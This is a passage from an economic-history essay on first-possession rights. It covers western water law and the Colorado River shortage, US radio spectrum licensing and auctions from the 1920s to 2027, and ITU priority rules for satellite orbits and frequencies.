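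Farmers in Colorado had the same difficulty as the miners. In 1872 a court there described the territory's land as "barren until awakened to fertility by nourishing streams of water". In 1879, during a drought, farmers along St. Vrain Creek broke a dam that the Left Hand Ditch Company used to send creek water into another valley. In *Coffin v. Left Hand Ditch* (1882) the Colorado Supreme Court sided with the company. It rejected riparian rights altogether and held that the first user kept priority wherever it used the water.

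Other western states and territories copied Colorado. Bryan Leonard and Gary Libecap's *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource* reports that prior appropriation became the dominant rule across almost 1.2 million square miles within about 20 years. Some riparian rights survived in the wetter states of California, Oregon and Washington.

### What secure priority built

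Under the riparian rule, a farmer whose fields lay five miles from a stream had no right to its water, and a farmer on the bank risked having to share with every newcomer who bought land upstream. Prior appropriation solved both problems and made claims easy to define. A claimant had to describe only his own diversion, without measuring the whole river, and later arrivals could judge from his ditch roughly how much water was left.

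Leonard and Libecap tested whether prior appropriation encouraged people to build irrigation works. They assembled records of about 7,800 water rights in eastern Colorado, dating from 1852 to 2013, with the location, size and date of each diversion and what its owners had invested in it. They added data on stream flows, soil quality and rainfall, and census figures on irrigated land and crops. In the version published in 2019, they estimated that prior appropriation had doubled investment in irrigation works, compared with what riparian rights would have supported, and had raised the value of farm output.

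No part of Colorado kept riparian rights, so Leonard and Libecap had to estimate what would have happened under them. The estimated doubling is therefore much less certain than the gains of Georgia's lottery winners. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because so much of the farmland would not have qualified for a riparian right.

In their 2015 draft, Leonard and Libecap argue that the rush for water wasted little, but they count one important exception as a real loss. Settlers could see where a stream ran and how steep the ground was, but they did not know how often the stream would fail. Many claimed water in wet years, so they claimed too much and built ditches that later ran dry.

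They also call the process fair because all the claimants started with equally little information. At most, this shows that it was fair among settlers, since Native nations had already been living along many of these streams for generations.

### Waste, and the trouble with selling

Suppose the hay farmer floods his field with all 50 units. The crop consumes 30, and the other 20 drain back into the river, where somebody downstream uses them. With better pipes he could grow the same hay by taking only 35, but he has little reason to buy them. If he takes less for long enough, he may lose his right to the other 15, and some states would not let him sell what he had saved.

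Critics of prior appropriation call this "use it or lose it", and it does discourage saving water. But the waste can be smaller than it looks. The hay consumes 30 units whether or not the farmer saves water, and the runoff returns to the river, so the flow below the farm is the same. The loss is larger when the runoff goes where no one can use it, or when the crop is worth much less than a town would pay for the water.

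Selling the water to the town could fix that last problem. Farming still accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the water consumed in the West, according to research that Leonard and Libecap cite, so there should be plenty of willing buyers and sellers. But if the hay farmer sells all 50 units to a town that pipes them away, his downstream neighbour loses the 20 that used to drain back. To protect the neighbour, the law usually lets the farmer sell only the 30 that his crop consumes. Somebody has to measure that amount, and anyone downstream can dispute it, so the cost of engineers and lawyers can easily use up the gain from a small sale.

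Some economists would replace dated rights with percentage shares of the river's annual flow, which would be easier to trade. With a share of 50/120, the hay farmer would receive about 35 units on average instead of 50, and he would reasonably want compensation. Leonard and Libecap complain that critics seldom count what such a conversion would cost, or what the old rule contributed when people were deciding whether to build canals. Both complaints seem right to me, but neither shows that a rule that helped settle Colorado in 1870 suits a region of large cities.

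### A compact based on wet years

The slower-growing states along the Colorado River worried about prior appropriation. In 1922 the US Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a dispute between Wyoming and Colorado. This meant faster-growing California might establish senior rights to much of the river before its neighbours had built many canals. The seven states agreed to divide the water in advance.

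Their compact, signed that year, gave 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot supplies about three Phoenix homes for a year. The Upper Basin could now reserve water for future use without having to use it first.

The division of the Colorado River was based on its flow between 1906 and 1921, which averaged about 18 million acre-feet a year (Bureau of Reclamation, *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*). Those years were unusually wet. From 2020 to 2024, total use, including Mexico's share and evaporation, averaged only 13.1 million acre-feet a year (Colorado Politics, *New federal plan sets short-term rules for Colorado River management*, 2026). Even at about that level, use has exceeded the river's inflow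 in most years since 2000.

The states disagree about who should bear the shortfall. *Arizona Guide to Expiration of the 2007 Operating Guidelines* (2025) sets out the relevant clause, which bars the Upper Basin from depleting the flow to the Lower Basin below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. If the river yields 12 million acre-feet a year and the Upper Basin must always send 7.5 million downstream, it keeps 4.5 million and bears the whole shortfall.

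Upper Basin officials read the clause differently, saying they promised only not to deplete the river themselves and that the climate has depleted it instead. The argument became urgent this autumn. The Arizona Daily Star's *CAP joins lawsuit against US over Colorado River cuts* reports that ten-year deliveries had fallen below 82.5 million acre-feet for the first time, according to Brenda Burman, who runs the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson. The 82.5 million figure includes a share of the water the United States owes Mexico under a 1944 treaty.

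### Imperial's farms and Arizona's canal

Within the Lower Basin, California has 4.4 million acre-feet a year, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 0.3 million. The largest user is the Imperial Irrigation District, which supplies farms in the desert of southeastern California. Farmers there began diverting the river in 1901, and the district can now take about 3.1 million acre-feet a year, more than Arizona's entire share. The Metropolitan Water District, which serves 19 million people around Los Angeles and San Diego, ranks behind Imperial in priority.

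Burman's canal, the Central Arizona Project, came much later. In 1968, California's members of Congress agreed to support it on condition that California's 4.4 million acre-feet took priority. In an earlier round of shortages, federal officials told Arizona and Nevada to cut back but spared California because of its senior claims (LAist, *‘Beyond awful’ Colorado River forecasts put water talks under pressure*).

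This is a strong case of rule persistence, since a date from 1901 still determines whose water supply is at risk. It is weaker evidence of holder persistence. Farmers who recently bought land in Imperial probably paid for the water through the land price, so much of the gain may have gone to earlier owners.

### Tribal rights

Some of the oldest rights on western rivers belong to tribes that have received little of the water. In Montana, settlers upstream of the Fort Belknap reservation diverted the Milk River and claimed priority because they had used it first. In *Winters v. United States* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that the 1888 agreement creating the reservation had also reserved enough water for it. Such rights generally date from the reservation's creation, and tribes do not lose them by leaving the water unused.

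*Winters* did not settle how much water each tribe had. In *Arizona v. California* (1963), the Court held that five reservations along the lower Colorado had rights to enough water to irrigate all the land they practicably could, about 900,000 acre-feet a year in total. Many other tribes had to wait for lawsuits or settlements to determine their share, and some are still waiting. In 2023 the Court ruled that an 1868 treaty did not oblige the federal government to take active steps to secure water for the Navajo Nation.

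Tribes also need canals and pumps to use their water. Until these are built, the water flows on to the next user, who pays nothing for it. Settlements have brought some tribes water through the Central Arizona Project, but the canal's rights are junior, and Burman says that cuts could stop deliveries to 11 tribes. Under the Interior Department's *Colorado River Guidelines for Coordinated Operations of Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), a federal pool of stored water may replace up to a quarter of what tribes lose in 2027 and 2028, after the government has met its existing settlement obligations.

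### Paying senior users to take less

Cities with junior rights can avoid some shortages by paying farmers. In 1984 California's water regulator found that Imperial was wasting water, much of which ran into the Salton Sea, a salty lake where nobody could reuse it. In 1988 Metropolitan agreed to pay for canal linings and other improvements in exchange for the water these projects saved, about 100,000 acre-feet a year.

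The federal government has since become a major buyer. In 2022 it offered Lower Basin users between $330 and $400 for each acre-foot they left in Lake Mead, the river's largest reservoir, with the highest price for a three-year commitment. At $400, a district that left 100,000 acre-feet would keep its right and collect $40 million in taxpayer-funded rent from its founding allocation.

Agencies can also store saved water in Lake Mead and take it out later, which weakens the incentive to use water just to avoid losing it. Under the rules for 2027 and 2028, most such deposits lose 10 per cent at the start and then 3 per cent a year to evaporation. A deposit of 1,000 acre-feet becomes 900, then 873 a year later. Most deposits must be water that the agency would otherwise have used.

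Payments for saving water depend on the payer's budget. Federal spending on water conservation across the basin fell from $675 million in the 18 months before the second Trump administration to $200 million in its first 18 months, according to research reported in KJZZ's *Spending on Colorado River water conservation down by 70% under Trump administration* (2026). Metropolitan has offered to pay farm agencies to help with the next round of cuts, but they had not accepted by mid-November (KJZZ, *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*, 2026). Imperial's managers said they were open to helping, and its board continued a separate plan that could save about 160,000 acre-feet in 2026.

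A senior district can hold out because juniors lose their water first, but it can't do so indefinitely. If Lake Mead falls below 950 feet above sea level, the dam can release much less water, and even the oldest right is worth little if water can't get past it.

### The rules after 2026

The main agreements for running Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, expire at the end of 2026, and the seven states failed to agree on replacements. By August the two reservoirs together held 12.5 million acre-feet, the least since Lake Powell began filling in 1963, according to the Interior Department's *Record of Decision* (2026). On 21 August the department adopted its own framework, which runs to 2036, and issued detailed rules for the first two years.

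These rules cut the Lower Basin's supply by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. The Upper Basin faces only voluntary targets, as KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* (2026) explains. Arizona, California and Nevada have proposed a way to divide the cut among themselves. The table compares their proposal with an equal percentage cut for each state.

| | Normal supply (acre-feet) | Proposed cut | Equal percentage cut |
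|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 2,800,000 | 760,000 (27%) | 467,000 (17%) |
| California | 4,400,000 | 440,000 (10%) | 733,000 (17%) |
| Nevada | 300,000 | 50,000 (17%) | 50,000 (17%) |

California would give up water that strict seniority would let it keep, but much less than it would lose if all three states shared the cut equally. If the states don't sign, the department will divide the cut under existing law, and Arizona will probably bear most of it. Seniority therefore affects the deal even when the states agree not to apply it in full.

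The three states sent the federal government a draft in late November, but Imperial is not part of it, according to KJZZ's *Arizona moves toward finalizing Colorado River agreement, but uncertainty in California remains* (2026). Metropolitan may have to supply most or all of California's 440,000 acre-feet, and as of 2 December its board had not approved a plan to do so. Arizona's legislature must also approve the agreement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Arizona's chief negotiator thinks the states could settle some details after that date if everyone has agreed in principle.

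Nevada sued over the federal plan on 24 August, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge*, and Arizona asked to join the case in October. Both states want the Interior Department to spread the cuts more evenly across the basin. The government's response is due by 10 December (Cowboy State Daily, *AG*, 2026). Chris Brown, a lawyer who handles water cases for Wyoming, thinks only the US Supreme Court can decide what the 1922 compact requires.

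## Radio spectrum in the United States

Spectrum is the range of frequencies that radio equipment can use. Growing crops uses up river water, but transmitting does not use up a frequency, which is fully available again as soon as the transmission stops. Frequencies are scarce because nearby transmitters interfere with each other if they use the same frequency or ones too close together. A receiver then picks up both signals, and the listener may understand neither. A right to spectrum is therefore mainly a right to stop others from transmitting on it.

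Engineers measure frequency in waves per second, or hertz. A kilohertz is a thousand hertz and a megahertz is a million. Low frequencies pass through walls more easily than high ones, and a wider band can carry more information. New technology keeps changing which frequencies are valuable.

### Stations claim the air

Congress wrote the Radio Act of 1912 with telegraph messages in mind. Under the act, the secretary of commerce issued free licences that did not give anyone exclusive use of a frequency. Regular broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 the country had 576 stations (Hazlett 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). The Commerce Department had put them on a single frequency, so stations in the same town had to take turns.

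In 1923 a federal court ruled that Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, could not refuse anyone a licence, though he could choose each station's frequency and hours. Hoover opened about 70 channels and gave the larger stations the clearest ones. When the channels filled up, he dealt with new applications very slowly, and later agreed to broadcasters' request to issue no more licences. Under this system of first possession, latecomers could enter only by buying a station, and the department would transfer its licence along with the equipment.

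Station prices rose quickly. The Chicago Tribune bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor asked for a free licence, the Commerce Department replied in January 1926 that every channel was taken. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that buying a station would cost the federation $250,000. Later that year RCA paid $1 million for the New York station WEAF, and $800,000 of that was for the frequency.

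Zenith, a radio company in Chicago, ended this system by broadcasting on a frequency that Hoover had not assigned to it. In April 1926 a federal court ruled that he had no power to stop it, and in July the acting attorney general agreed. As the Federal Judicial Center explains, Hoover still had to license everyone who applied, but stations could now ignore the frequency, power and hours set in their licences. By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air, and roughly as many existing ones had moved to frequencies they preferred.

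### The Oak Leaves case

In September 1926, one Chicago station moved to a frequency 40 kilohertz from that of WGN, the Chicago Tribune's station. The Tribune sued in an Illinois court, in a case known as *Oak Leaves* after the rival station. WGN had spent money on its programmes and printed its schedule in the newspaper every day, and listeners had learned where on the dial to find it.

The judge, Francis Wilson, had no radio cases to follow. He compared WGN's position to that of a business whose competitors may not copy the name its customers know it by. He noted that stations were already buying and selling wavelengths and, by custom, avoiding interference with each other. In November he held that "priority of time creates a superiority in right" and ordered the newcomer to stay at least 50 kilohertz from WGN's frequency.

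Wilson also drew an analogy with riparian rights, but his rule was much closer to prior appropriation. Like the California judges who had protected the first miner to divert a creek, he was turning a custom among early claimants into law. His order was temporary and came from a single trial court, so other courts might not have followed it. Other stations soon filed similar claims.

### The Radio Act and General Order 40

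Congress responded within weeks, passing a resolution in December 1926 that required stations to sign away any claim to own their frequencies. The Radio Act of 23 February 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission, which could issue licences for up to three years if they served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Owners could still sell a station with official approval, but the frequency remained public.

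The commission began by sending stations back to the frequencies Hoover had assigned them, although every station could formally lose its place within three years. When two stations had otherwise equal claims, it preferred the one with the longer record of continuous service. It insisted that this preference was not a property right, since a much better newcomer could still win. But it also favoured stations with money, good equipment and a full schedule, and the established commercial stations usually had all of these.

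The commission then reduced the number of stations. It refused to renew 83 licences in July 1927, and in May 1928 it told 164 stations to show why they deserved to continue. More than 60 of these closed.

General Order 40, which took effect on 11 November 1928, moved most of the remaining stations to new frequencies. It set aside 40 "clear" channels, each for one powerful station that people could hear over long distances at night. Other stations had to share channels. The commission let some large stations, mostly affiliated with networks, raise their power to as much as 50,000 watts, ten times the previous limit. Educational stations mostly got part-time slots, and their number fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933.

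The early claimants therefore kept their priority but not their original frequencies. When the commission reallocated frequencies, it gave them the best assignments. This was grandfathering, even though under the law there was no property to pass on.

### Rescue or bargain

In the usual account, the Act ended the chaos in radio. The Supreme Court took this view in 1943, when Justice Felix Frankfurter compared radio regulation to traffic control and argued that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one.

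In a 1959 article, Coase attacked this reasoning. He pointed out that almost everything people want is scarce, and that prices usually settle who gets it. Two people cannot grow wheat and park cars on the same piece of land, but nobody concludes that the government should choose who farms. He blamed the trouble in 1926 on the lack of enforceable rights. He thought the government could create such rights and sell them to the highest bidder, and that Congress had chosen licensing by mistake because it had never seriously considered prices.

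Hazlett accepts Coase's economics but disputes his history. Officials had watched stations trade frequencies for years and had told Congress about it. The industry asked for a limit on the number of stations in 1925, when interference was not yet a serious problem. Hoover did not appeal against the Zenith ruling and refused to arrange a voluntary truce, although most broadcasters wanted one. Senator Clarence Dill, who wrote the bill that became the Radio Act, said openly that "chaos in the air will be righted as a matter of business". He wanted the law so that the government could control who broadcast.

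Hazlett therefore sees the Act as a bargain in which established stations received free channels and protection from new competitors, while politicians gained influence over a powerful new medium. The best evidence is the commission's decision in April 1927 not to widen the broadcast band. If overcrowding had been the main concern, opening more frequencies would have been the obvious remedy, and European countries were already using more of them for fewer stations. The commission said that listeners would have to buy new sets, but their old sets would still have received the existing stations.

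Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that Congress understood the alternative, but they think it had a better reason for rejecting it. Legislators feared that a few owners would buy up the stations and control public opinion. Representative Luther Johnson of Texas argued that if a trust bought every newspaper, somebody could always start another, but nobody could start another radio station once the frequencies had run out. Moss and Fein compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would also give a scarce thing to whoever valued it most. They add that the Act barred foreigners from holding licences. This left fewer potential buyers for stations, so a law designed purely to enrich the owners would probably not have included it.

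Moss and Fein explain well why Congress refused to let anyone own a frequency, but not why the commission then left the country with fewer independent voices. Hazlett's account does not explain why the large broadcasters failed to get the bill they had backed, which would have left licensing with Hoover's department. The evidence is consistent with Congress having mixed motives and the commission giving the industry most of what it wanted. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum in the 1934 Communications Act*, points out that Congress re-enacted the whole law in 1934, after seven years of watching it work. This suggests that Congress was content with the results, though it could also reflect a reluctance to reopen the argument.

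The early stations would have done well in either case. Under *Oak Leaves* they would have had permanent rights based on priority, and under the Radio Act they had temporary licences that the commission nearly always renewed. The losers from the Act were those who might have opened unused frequencies. Hazlett also objects to Coase's proposal because, by the time anybody thought of an auction, the spectrum already had occupants, and selling it would have meant taking it from them. The same objection applies to most founding allocations.

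### From hearings to lotteries

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took over from the Radio Commission in 1934. When several applicants wanted the same new licence, it held a comparative hearing to decide which would best serve the public. According to Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum*, the FCC used this method until 1981. Applicants couldn't bid for licences, so they spent money on lawyers, engineers and political connections, much as settlers on the frontier had spent resources racing to claim land.

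The radio networks also won the best television assignments, so their advantage in radio carried over to television. Hazlett cites estimates that the most valuable television licences, held by 492 stations, yielded rents of about $847 million in 1975, or about $1.7 million per station, measured in 1985 dollars. As with farmland in Imperial, later buyers probably paid for this income in the price of the station.

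In the early 1980s the FCC planned two cellular licences for mobile phone service in each local market. It reserved one for the local telephone company, so an established company again gained a new right because of the position it already held. The FCC held hearings to award the other licence in the 30 largest markets, but these were so slow that it used lotteries for the rest. New companies formed to prepare standard applications for anyone who would pay, and the FCC received nearly 400,000 applications.

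Many winners had no intention of running a phone network. A group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for $41 million. As Coase would have predicted, the licence reached a company that could use it, but the dentists kept the money. Companies also had to negotiate for years to assemble regional networks from licences scattered among such winners.

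The waste was larger than in Georgia's land lotteries, because Georgia had fixed the number of draws per man. Suppose a cellular licence will resell for $10 million and an application costs $1,000. Entering is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than 10,000 applicants. If 10,000 people apply, together they will have spent the full value of the licence on applications. The actual waste was probably smaller wherever fewer people applied, but applicants still spent money competing for licences under the lottery.

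### Auctions for newcomers

By 1990 Congress had allowed lotteries for cellular licences but still refused to allow auctions. It authorized auctions in 1993, and in July 1994 the FCC sold ten nationwide paging licences for about $617 million.

In these auctions the FCC offers many licences at once and takes bids in rounds. After each round, bidders can see the highest offer for every licence, and the auction continues until nobody wants to raise a bid. A company that is outbid for the Denver licence can bid for Phoenix instead, or stop bidding for both if they are useful only together. This reduces the need to resell licences afterwards.

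Auctions applied only to new licences. Existing broadcasters continued to renew theirs without paying. In the late 1990s the FCC also gave each full-power television station a second channel free of charge, so that stations could begin digital broadcasting without cutting off viewers who had older sets. Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, called this a giveaway.

The second channel was like a long, free loan, because each station had to give up one of its two channels once the switch to digital was complete in 2009. The government had already auctioned much of the spectrum they gave up in 2008, for about $19 billion. But stations kept their remaining channel without paying for it, and a digital channel can carry several programmes at once, while an analogue channel could carry only one. Congress had also ruled out an open auction of the new digital channels.

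### Buying the channels back

By the 2010s, phone companies were willing to pay far more than broadcasters for many frequencies. But they could not simply buy them from individual stations, because television licences did not permit mobile phone service, and a single station's channel was of little use to a company that wanted the same frequencies across the country.

Congress therefore authorised an "incentive auction", which the FCC held in 2016 and 2017. The FCC offered each television station a high price to give up its channel, then lowered it round by round. When a station dropped out, the FCC had to find room for it among the channels that would remain. Once no room was left for a station, its price stopped falling. Phone companies then bid for the frequencies that the FCC expected to clear.

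The FCC first tried to clear 126 megahertz, which would have cost $86.4 billion at the stations' prices, but phone companies bid only about $23 billion. The FCC then reduced its target three times, to 84 megahertz. This lowered the cost to just over $10 billion because the FCC no longer needed the most expensive stations. The phone companies bid $19.8 billion, which was enough. After paying 175 stations to give up their channels, the FCC sent more than $7 billion to the Treasury and used most of the rest to pay for other stations to move.

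The FCC forced satellite companies to give up part of the C-band, the range of frequencies they use to deliver programmes to television stations and cable systems. The companies had proposed to sell that part privately to phone companies, but the FCC held a public auction, which began in December 2020. Bids came to about $81 billion, including $45.5 billion from Verizon (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Sets Upper C-band Auction Schedule*). The winners also paid the satellite companies' moving costs, plus $9.7 billion (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July*) as a reward for moving early.

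The table compares both auctions with the sale of the upper C-band planned for 2027. The payments to incumbents exclude moving costs.

| | Television channels, 2016–17 | Lower C-band, 2020–21 | Upper C-band, 2027 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum sold to bidders | 70 MHz | 280 MHz | 160 MHz |
| Total bids | $19.8 billion | about $81 billion | $30–60 billion expected |
| Payments to incumbents | $10.05 billion | $9.7 billion | up to $6.3 billion |
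| Public revenue | more than $7 billion | about $81 billion | not yet known |

Television stations received about half of what the phone companies bid, while the satellite companies' reward was only about an eighth of the bids. One reason is that Congress had made the incentive auction voluntary for the stations, so the FCC had to pay enough to persuade each one it needed. The satellite companies had to leave regardless, and the FCC paid extra only for leaving quickly. Sharing the band also weakened their position, because none of them could sell any part of it alone.

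As intended, the payments moved frequencies to more valuable uses. This took a few years, whereas a court battle over cancelled licences might have taken much longer. But part of the new value went to companies that had done nothing to create it.

Most stations had changed hands since the 1920s or the 1950s, so the auction mostly did not reward the original claimants. Each buyer had paid for the value of a television licence. Few had paid for the chance that phone companies would one day want the frequency, because for most of that time nobody foresaw it. Some investors did foresee it, and bought struggling stations shortly before the auction to sell their channels. When a frequency becomes valuable for a new purpose, somebody has to decide who gets the increase in value, and that decision amounts to a second founding allocation. In this case the government gave part of the increase to whoever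 held the licence at the time.

### The upper C-band

The next spectrum auction starts on 27 April 2027. Congress required the FCC to auction at least 100 megahertz of the upper C-band by July 2027. Phone companies asked for 180 megahertz, and satellite companies wanted no more than 160. The FCC settled on 160 and will divide it into 3,248 licences, according to Quinn (2026), in *FCC Approves Upper C-Band Plan to Expand 5G Spectrum*. Buyers can begin service in the 75 largest markets in December 2030 and everywhere else in July 2031.

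The satellite companies estimate that moving will cost $4.33 billion. SES expects to spend most of that and says it must build and launch seven satellites. It also stands to receive much of the $6.3 billion reward. The maximum reward is about $39 million per megahertz sold, compared with about $35 million in the first C-band sale. The phone signals would interfere with the existing instruments that measure a plane's height, so airlines could receive another $5.7 billion to replace them.

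Other users have less bargaining power. Broadcasters who receive their programmes over the C-band opposed the sale. Rebecca Hanson, who heads a broadcasters' association, said that some of its members were already suffering after the first sale and that no alternative matched the band (TV Tech's *FCC Adopts Plan for C-Band Auction in July 2027* (2026)). Consumer groups asked the FCC to let tribes apply before the auction for free licences covering their own lands. The FCC had already decided against this, and by mid-November it had shown no sign of reconsidering.

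### EchoStar's sales

American licences often require the holder to build a network by a deadline. EchoStar, a satellite company controlled by its founder, Charlie Ergen, had accumulated a lot of spectrum through its Dish business. In 2025 the FCC opened inquiries into whether EchoStar was using its licences properly. EchoStar later told a federal court that it had been instructed to sell them or face losing them, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026) reports.

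EchoStar agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX for a total of $42.6 billion. AT&T paid $23 billion for 50 megahertz in a deal that closed on 28 July 2026. SpaceX is paying $19.6 billion for 65 megahertz and expects to complete its purchase in 2027 (Broadband Breakfast, *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale*, 2026). SpaceX wants the frequencies for a service that connects phones directly to satellites, according to Forrester (*FCC approves EchoStar's spectrum sale to SpaceX/AT&T*, 2026).

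The threat of forfeiture thus led to one of the largest spectrum sales in history. EchoStar was allowed to sell its licences at the market price, whereas a gold miner who stopped working his claim could lose it to another miner and receive nothing. If the FCC had taken the licences back, it could have auctioned them for the public, but this would have been slower than the sale because EchoStar would probably have sued, and the frequencies might have sat idle for years.

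EchoStar's gain depends on how it got each licence. The frequencies it sold to AT&T came mainly from two auctions, including the incentive auction of former television channels, where Dish had bid a total of about $13.5 billion. At 7 per cent interest, that sum would have grown to about $21 billion by July 2026, not far below the $23 billion AT&T paid.

The FCC originally licensed about 40 of the 65 megahertz going to SpaceX to satellite phone companies, without charging for the spectrum. Dish bought two of these companies out of bankruptcy for about $3 billion, and in 2012 the FCC changed the rules so that Dish could also use the frequencies for an ordinary mobile network. At the average price SpaceX is paying, these frequencies are worth about $12 billion. Invested at 7 per cent a year, Dish's $3 billion would have grown to only about $8 billion by 2027.

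These sums leave out what Dish spent on its network, and some of SpaceX's megahertz are more valuable than others. Still, they suggest that a later seller can gain less from a licence first sold at auction than from one first given away free, whose terms improve after somebody has bought it.

EchoStar's creditors have a claim on the proceeds too. Its pay-television and wireless subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in June, and companies that leased tower space to EchoStar are suing over unpaid rent. The FCC approved the sales only on condition that EchoStar set aside $2.4 billion in case the tower companies and others win.

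In October 2026 SpaceX also agreed to buy a nationwide set of lower frequencies, in the 800 MHz band, from the private-equity firm Grain Management for a reported $8 billion (Hearn, *Earthquake in the Sky*). Grain had acquired them from T-Mobile earlier that year (Asianet Newsable, *T, TMUS, VZ Stocks Plunge After-Hours As SpaceX Buys 800 MHz Spectrum*). Decades earlier, the FCC had given out many licences in this band for free, for two-way radios in taxis and delivery vans.

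## Satellite orbits and frequencies

An American spectrum licence is valid only in the United States, but a satellite in low orbit passes over dozens of countries in a day. Governments therefore coordinate satellite frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. For most satellites, the ITU grants priority on a first-come, first-served basis.

### Why orbits and frequencies are scarce

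A satellite in geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometres above the equator, circles the Earth at the same rate as the Earth turns. It seems to stand still from the ground, so a dish on a roof can point at it permanently. No other orbit has this property.

The geostationary orbit is about 265,000 kilometres around, so satellites could physically fit much closer together than they do. They are spaced out to avoid interference, because a small dish can't separate the signals of two satellites that are close together in the sky and use the same frequency. If they have to be two degrees apart, only 180 fit in the whole orbit. Satellites can be closer together if they use different frequencies or serve different regions. *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit* points out that the positions facing land are the most valuable.

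Satellites in low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, cross the sky in minutes, so an operator needs many of them to provide constant service. When satellites from two systems line up above the same dish, they interfere with each other unless one changes frequency or points its beam elsewhere. These alignments become more common as systems grow. Low orbits are also getting crowded, with about 17,000 satellites now operating in space, according to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*.

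### How a filing becomes a right

A company can't apply to the ITU itself, so its government files on its behalf. The usual steps are:

1. The government sends the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau the planned orbit, frequencies, power and coverage. The date on which the Bureau receives a complete request fixes the system's place in the queue and starts a seven-year clock.
2. The Bureau checks the request, identifies other systems that it might affect, and publishes it. Other governments have four months to respond.
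3. The newcomer negotiates with governments that filed earlier. It may have to lower its power, move its satellite or avoid some frequencies.
4. The government notifies the Bureau of the final details. As the ITU explains, the first notice must arrive before the seven years are up.
5. The Bureau enters the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register, which gives them international recognition. The operator must also bring them into use within the seven years, by keeping a working satellite in orbit for 90 days. Otherwise the filing lapses.

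Newcomers have to coordinate with systems still awaiting registration as well as those already in the register, so a satellite that nobody has built can create difficulties for everyone who files after it. A text in the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* shows that this coordination rule already applied in the 1970s.

Suppose two low-orbit systems line up over a city a tenth of the time. If they shared the frequency equally at those moments, each would lose 5 per cent of its service there. If the later system must always give way, it loses 10 per cent and the earlier one loses nothing. A third system that must avoid both could lose 20 per cent.

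Both sides are supposed to cooperate, but the earlier filer loses little by waiting. If the talks fail, the newcomer can still ask the Bureau to register its system, on condition that it immediately stops any harmful interference with the earlier one. Investors may hesitate to pay for a satellite on those terms.

Officially, this advantage is temporary. ITU members have resolved that registration gives no country "any permanent priority" and must not prevent others from setting up systems. In practice, an operator can keep its priority for as long as it keeps replacing old satellites with new ones in the same position. It can also suspend use for up to three years without losing its rights.

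### The Bogotá Declaration

By the mid-1970s, a few rich countries had launched nearly all the geostationary satellites. Colombia, Congo, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya, Uganda and Zaire met in Bogotá and, on 3 December 1976, claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above their territory. Brazil attended as an observer.

They argued that the orbit was a scarce natural resource and could soon fill up. A 1978 study reproduced by the Space Studies Institute cites a description of the claim as a "counterpoise" to "de facto appropriation by states with advanced technology".

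The main legal obstacle was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars countries from claiming any part of space. The claim would also have done nothing for most poor countries. Nepal and Chad, for example, are not on the equator, so they would have had to ask the new owners for a position. Other governments never accepted the claim. At an ITU conference in 2015, 17 of them, including the United States, Germany and Japan, still formally refused to recognise it.

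### Positions reserved for every country

Developing countries had more success inside the ITU. In 1977 its members adopted a plan that gave countries in Europe, Africa, Asia and Oceania their own orbital positions and channels for satellite television. A similar plan for the Americas followed in 1983. In 1988 the members reserved at least one position for every country for other communications, such as telephone and data links.

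The plans covered only certain frequencies. For other frequencies, the ITU uses coordination procedures that aim to meet countries' actual requirements (Henri, 2014). The ITU therefore reserves positions for future use in the planned frequencies and gives priority to whoever files first in the rest.

Many of the reserved positions have never had a satellite. A reservation costs a government almost nothing, but building and launching a geostationary satellite can cost several hundred million dollars. The planners also assumed each satellite would serve one country, whereas commercial operators usually wanted to reach several.

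British Satellite Broadcasting began television service from the United Kingdom's reserved position in 1990. Its rival, Sky, used a Luxembourg company's satellite, which operated outside the plan and could broadcast to much of Europe. The two broadcasters merged that November, and the new company kept using the Luxembourg satellite.

Countries cannot sell a reservation outright, but they can license a company to use it. Canada licensed a company called Ciel to use a position at 129 degrees west, and Dish leased capacity on Ciel's satellite to broadcast to American homes.

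The plans let other operators add satellites if they protected the reserved positions. This put idle frequencies to use, but interference from the added satellites gradually made some reservations much less useful. In 2019 ITU members let the countries with the worst-affected television reservations apply for replacements. The reservations kept a place for latecomers, though sometimes a poor one, but did little to help them pay for a satellite.

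### Tonga and the paper satellites

Between 1988 and 1990 Tonga, a Pacific kingdom of about 100,000 people, filed for 16 geostationary positions, although it had no satellites. After objections from Intelsat, the international consortium that ran most of the world's satellite links, Tonga reduced its claim and ended up with six. Its agent, Tongasat, offered to lease each one for about $2 million a year.

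Tonga had found an easier way than the Bogotá countries to profit from the orbit. It filed early under the first come, first served rule instead of challenging it. Tonga did this without having any satellites, and any other government could do the same. Governments filed for many "paper satellites", systems that existed only in the paperwork, and later applicants had to coordinate with all of them.

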